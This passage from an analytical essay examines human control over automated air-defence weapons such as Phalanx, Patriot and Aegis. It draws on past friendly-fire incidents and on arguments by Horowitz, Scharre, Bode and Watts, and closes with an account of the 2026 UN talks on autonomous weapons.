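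The proposed limit matches practice well in a home port in peacetime, but less well elsewhere. American crews fired the land-based Phalanx over Baghdad for years, and over a working airport in Kabul. In the best-documented procedure, an officer ordered each engagement, which arguably takes the gun outside the ICRC's definition. If it does, the limit would allow crews to fire over Baghdad on an officer's order but forbid them to switch the same gun to automatic. That would protect aircraft from a computer's mistake, but falling metal would endanger the people below equally in either mode.

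A port under attack is a harder case. At Novorossiysk, Russian crews faced missiles and drones while berthed beside a city. A strict ban on automatic fire near civilians would still apply when a missile might hit the ship or the houses behind it. With the invented figures used earlier for a port that has received a warning, automatic fire prevents far more deaths than it causes.

The ICRC's wording leaves some room for this, because it lists the absence of civilians as an example of a limit and allows exclusion zones as a way to achieve it. An airport can stop flights at short notice, but nobody can empty a city in the 19 minutes a missile might take to reach Novorossiysk. A limit on where the weapon is used therefore works best as a default, with a written exception for an attack that is expected or under way.

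### Commanders who already control the gun

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) uses Phalanx to argue that people can exercise judgement over a weapon without approving every shot. A commander authorises the crew to use the gun to protect the ship. An operator normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, says navies have used Phalanx "safely for decades".

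Horowitz would drop the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests closer supervision than even ordinary guided missiles get. He cares that an informed person decides to use force and answers for the result. The practice in port fits this view well, since navies ordered captains to disable their guns there even though no treaty required it.

The safety record gives his argument some support. The publicly known accidents with Phalanx killed two people, one hit by bullets aboard the Iwo Jima and one by a drone's wreckage aboard the Antrim. That is few for a gun that has been at sea since 1980 on hundreds of ships. But if the guns are usually off or in manual, the record is evidence of the crews' caution more than of the computer's accuracy, and it would not show that leaving the gun in automatic near an airport is safe.

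The American crews who operate Aegis are the best example of this caution. They test their firing rules in advance, and in the demonstration Scharre watched, they made the weapons live only when they meant to shoot. Safety researchers use the term "high-reliability organisation" for groups, such as flight-deck crews on aircraft carriers, that run dangerous equipment for long periods with few accidents. These groups avoid accidents by practising constantly and treating small faults as warnings.

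Scharre contrasts the Aegis crews with those of Patriot, an American land-based air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait detected an object descending towards them, which was a British Tornado jet returning to base. Because of its descending path, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

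Identification friend or foe did not help, because the Tornado was not transmitting its signal and the Patriot lacked the codes to read it anyway. The crew were using older equipment than they had trained on, which could not connect to the rest of their battalion's network. The officer in charge, a 22-year-old lieutenant, asked other units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, though their radars might have been in the wrong place to detect it. With seconds to decide, the crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

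The Army then ordered Patriot crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers in standby, so that the system could track targets but not fire. On 2 April, another crew's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from a second Patriot radar nearby. The commander ordered the launchers out of standby. The system was still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it immediately launched two interceptors. They found no missile, locked on to an American F/A-18 that was correctly identifying itself, and killed its pilot.

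Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the coalition's forces, and Patriots successfully engaged all nine. But three of the 12 engagements that involved a Patriot were between friendly forces, including one in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot's radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had not corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training.

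Both shootdowns resemble what could happen in a harbour. The Tornado was descending to land, as an airliner does over a port beside a runway. In the second case, standby protected the F/A-18 only until the commander ended it in response to a false alarm. A ship's crew who rearmed their gun after a warning would be in much the same position, and interference between the radars of ships moored together could cause a false alarm.

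Aegis crews have made mistakes similar to those of Patriot crews. People aboard two Aegis cruisers, Vincennes and Gettysburg, decided to fire at the wrong aircraft. These cases weaken the argument that training explains the difference between Patriot and Aegis. If training does explain it, armies could raise Patriot crews to the standard of Aegis crews, and new treaty rules would add little.

Scharre doubts that good habits are enough. He writes that even the best training and testing can only approximate war, in which enemies adapt and events surprise everyone. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to correct a fault. A quiet harbour is the easy case, because the traffic is familiar and the gun can stay off. The crew's reliability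 matters most when the port is attacked, which is the situation they have practised least.

The history of the American weapon postures is also evidence against relying on training alone. The U.S. Navy adopted them after trained sailors on the Saratoga fired two missiles into a friendly ship, and the strictest posture requires removing the firing devices from the weapons. The practice therefore supports binding rules backed by physical safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a navy or a treaty should set those rules.

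### A human role that has shrunk

Bode and Watts argue that air defence systems have set a bad precedent. As engineers automated more of the work, operators kept the job of approving or stopping a shot but lost the time and information they needed to judge it. Decades of routine use made this seem normal. They call the result a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate, although no government ever announced it. They worry that a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" could accept whatever operators do now.

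Their catalogue covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. These are 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they looked for upgrades that had changed the operator's role. Where data existed, they also recorded how quickly the system can fire in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

Many close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing. The Russian S-400, a long-range missile system, takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets. If 36 targets appeared at once, an operator with ten seconds to check them all would have about a quarter of a second for each.

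Bode and Watts also studied four sets of shootdowns:

- Iran Air Flight 655, which Vincennes shot down in 1988
- Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people
- Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020 with Tor missiles, killing 176 people
- the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft

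They conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, operators have real control only if they understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around them, and can question the computer's choice. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, because nobody had taught them about the known fault, they were cut off from the network, and they had seconds to decide.

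Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they target munitions, work within tight limits and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts think this assessment is too generous.

They also quote a British defence minister, who told Parliament in 2014 that a human has to authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. The minister may have meant that a person approves each shot, or only that a person switches the gun to automatic. If "authorise" can cover both, the word is too vague to show whether a person controls each shot.

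The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down the jet towing its target, even though the gun was reportedly in manual mode. A person had to approve firing, but that approval did not serve as a check on what the gun was aiming at. The soldiers in Baghdad, who sometimes had three seconds to react, were not much better able to make that check.

But the catalogue describes what systems can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that crews may not use the automatic features. They could not see the rules of engagement, and they relied partly on manufacturers' marketing. What is known about actual use is partly evidence against their argument. Decades after automatic fire became available, Captain Galluch was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no automatic firing rules active. If handing decisions to the computer had become normal, we would expect him to have been less reluctant to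 do it.

Automation also explains only part of the shootdowns. People chose to fire at all three airliners, and aboard Vincennes the crew misread accurate data that Aegis had recorded. Bode and Watts could reply that a crew with only minutes to interpret a computer's display is bound to misread it sometimes. That is a fair point about the design, but it does not show that less automation would have saved the aircraft.

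Horowitz is satisfied if a responsible person makes an informed decision to use the weapon, but Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive. An earlier decision is sound only while the facts behind it still hold. In open sea, with a missile raid expected and no airliners nearby, they may hold for hours. Under a flight path with a landing every two minutes, 30 new aircraft arrive every hour, and the captain had no information about any of them when deciding that morning. An early decision is therefore a reasonable basis for automatic fire at sea but a poor one in port.

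### What better recognition software would change

All three arguments are based on weapons with old computers. Phalanx cannot identify an aircraft, but modern software can recognise objects in camera images and compare a radar track with published flight data. The table gives estimates of how much such software would have helped in past cases.

| Case | What went wrong | Would better recognition have helped? |
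|---|---|---|
| Jarrett, 1991 | The gun fired at chaff | Probably |
| Yugiri, 1996 | The gun fired at the jet towing the target | Probably, if the software could block the shot |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The computer classified a jet as a missile | Probably |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | The radar showed a missile that did not exist | Perhaps, if the interceptors could recognise a friendly jet |
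| El Paso, 1989 | Bullets hit a ship beyond the target | Only if the software recognised that the drone was already falling |
| Antrim, 1983 | Wreckage hit the ship | No |
| Lake Erie, 1994 | The gun fired during maintenance | No |
| Stark, 1987 | The gun was in standby | Indirectly, if the captain had trusted it enough to use automatic mode |

Recognition software could therefore prevent many of the mistaken shots. It would need to be extremely accurate to make automatic fire sensible in a quiet port, because real attacks there are rare. Suppose 300 airliners a day pass a berthed ship, and the crew have set the gun's speed limits low enough to engage drones, so that only the software can distinguish an airliner from a weapon. If it mistakes one airliner in 100,000 for a missile, it will do so about once every 11 months (300 ÷ 100,000 = 0.003 mistakes a day).

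If attacks occur once in 10 million days, as assumed earlier, false alarms would outnumber real attacks by 30,000 to one. If a warning raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100 a day, the same software would detect about three real attacks for each false alarm. Better recognition would lower the risk in both situations, but the same setting still would not suit both.

The software would also be harder to predict than Phalanx's fixed rules. The ICRC warns that machine learning makes it extremely difficult for people to understand, predict and explain how a weapon works. Testing helps, but a 2015 U.S. Air Force report cited by Scharre found that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all. Fixed rules don't rule out errors either, as the chaff incident and the Patriot errors show.

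One way to limit the danger would be to let the recognition software block a shot but never start one. An error in the software could then leave the ship undefended against a missile, but it could not make the gun fire at an aircraft that today's rules would exclude as a target.

Better recognition would do little about the bullets that miss. A gun that identified every missile perfectly would still fire perhaps 200 rounds at each one, and most would miss. A computer with a map could hold fire when houses lay behind the target, but in a harbour like Portsmouth that would rule out most directions. Wreckage would also still fall along the missile's path. Better recognition could even increase these harms if captains trusted the gun enough to leave it on in port, since it would then fire there more often.

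Recognition software would also not settle who is responsible for a mistake. The ICRC holds that legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon. A captain who leaves Phalanx in automatic beneath a flight path can foresee from the published rules that an airliner might qualify as a target, but a captain with recognition software would have to rely on other people's tests and could not foresee which aircraft it would misidentify. According to Scharre, no one was found to be at fault in either of the two Patriot shootdowns, which killed three airmen.

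### Weapons that leave the operator behind

A ship's gun is unusually easy to switch off because it is bolted to the deck and its crew live beside it and hold the firing key. Its bullets also travel only a few kilometres. A weapon that flies away from its operators has few of these safeguards.

Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that would use computer vision to find its own target in an area where the enemy jams communications. Nobody could override it after launch. He considers the decision to launch enough human judgement, as it is for today's radar-guided missiles. This is convincing for a missile that flies for about a minute into airspace the pilot has just checked, but less so for a weapon that searches for hours. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, looks for enemy radars over a wide area and destroys them without human approval. A drone that flew at 50 m/s for two hours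 would cover 360 km, and much could change during the flight.

In the Zuoying accident, leaving a connector unplugged would have kept the Taiwanese missile on the ship. Nothing in the ship's locked cabinets could have affected the missile after launch, and at twice the speed of sound it would have covered the 74 km to the fishing boat in under two minutes.

For such weapons, limits that people set before launch must largely replace the off switch. These could restrict the search area, flight time, kinds of target and number of strikes, much as the ICRC proposes. A recall signal would also help, but an enemy can jam a radio link more easily than it can interfere with a key in a console.

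The firing key keeps the system safe unless someone actively arms it. Designers could apply the same principle to drones by making them abandon an attack whenever they lose contact with their operator. But armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep attacking when communications fail, so a drone that broke off its attack under jamming would lose much of its military value.

### The UN talks of 2026

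Governments discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for urgent negotiations on binding rules. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people.

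Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the treaty's review conference in Geneva launch those negotiations in November. The conference ended on 21 November without launching them. It gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

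ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate start to negotiations. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

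The outcome changes nothing for ships in port today. The experts already have a draft text, which the ICRC says would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest by target, area, duration, situation and scale. Phalanx would presumably be restricted.

Horowitz and the ICRC disagree less than the dispute in Geneva suggests. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield, one with less for the software to confuse. He would let commanders and testers judge how clean is clean enough, whereas the ICRC wants a legal limit. For a ship at a pier, it matters most whether the final text forbids automatic fire where civilians are present or only tells commanders to take them into account. A ban would write into law what navies already do in peacetime, but its drafters would have to say what a crew may do when a missile is heading for the harbour.
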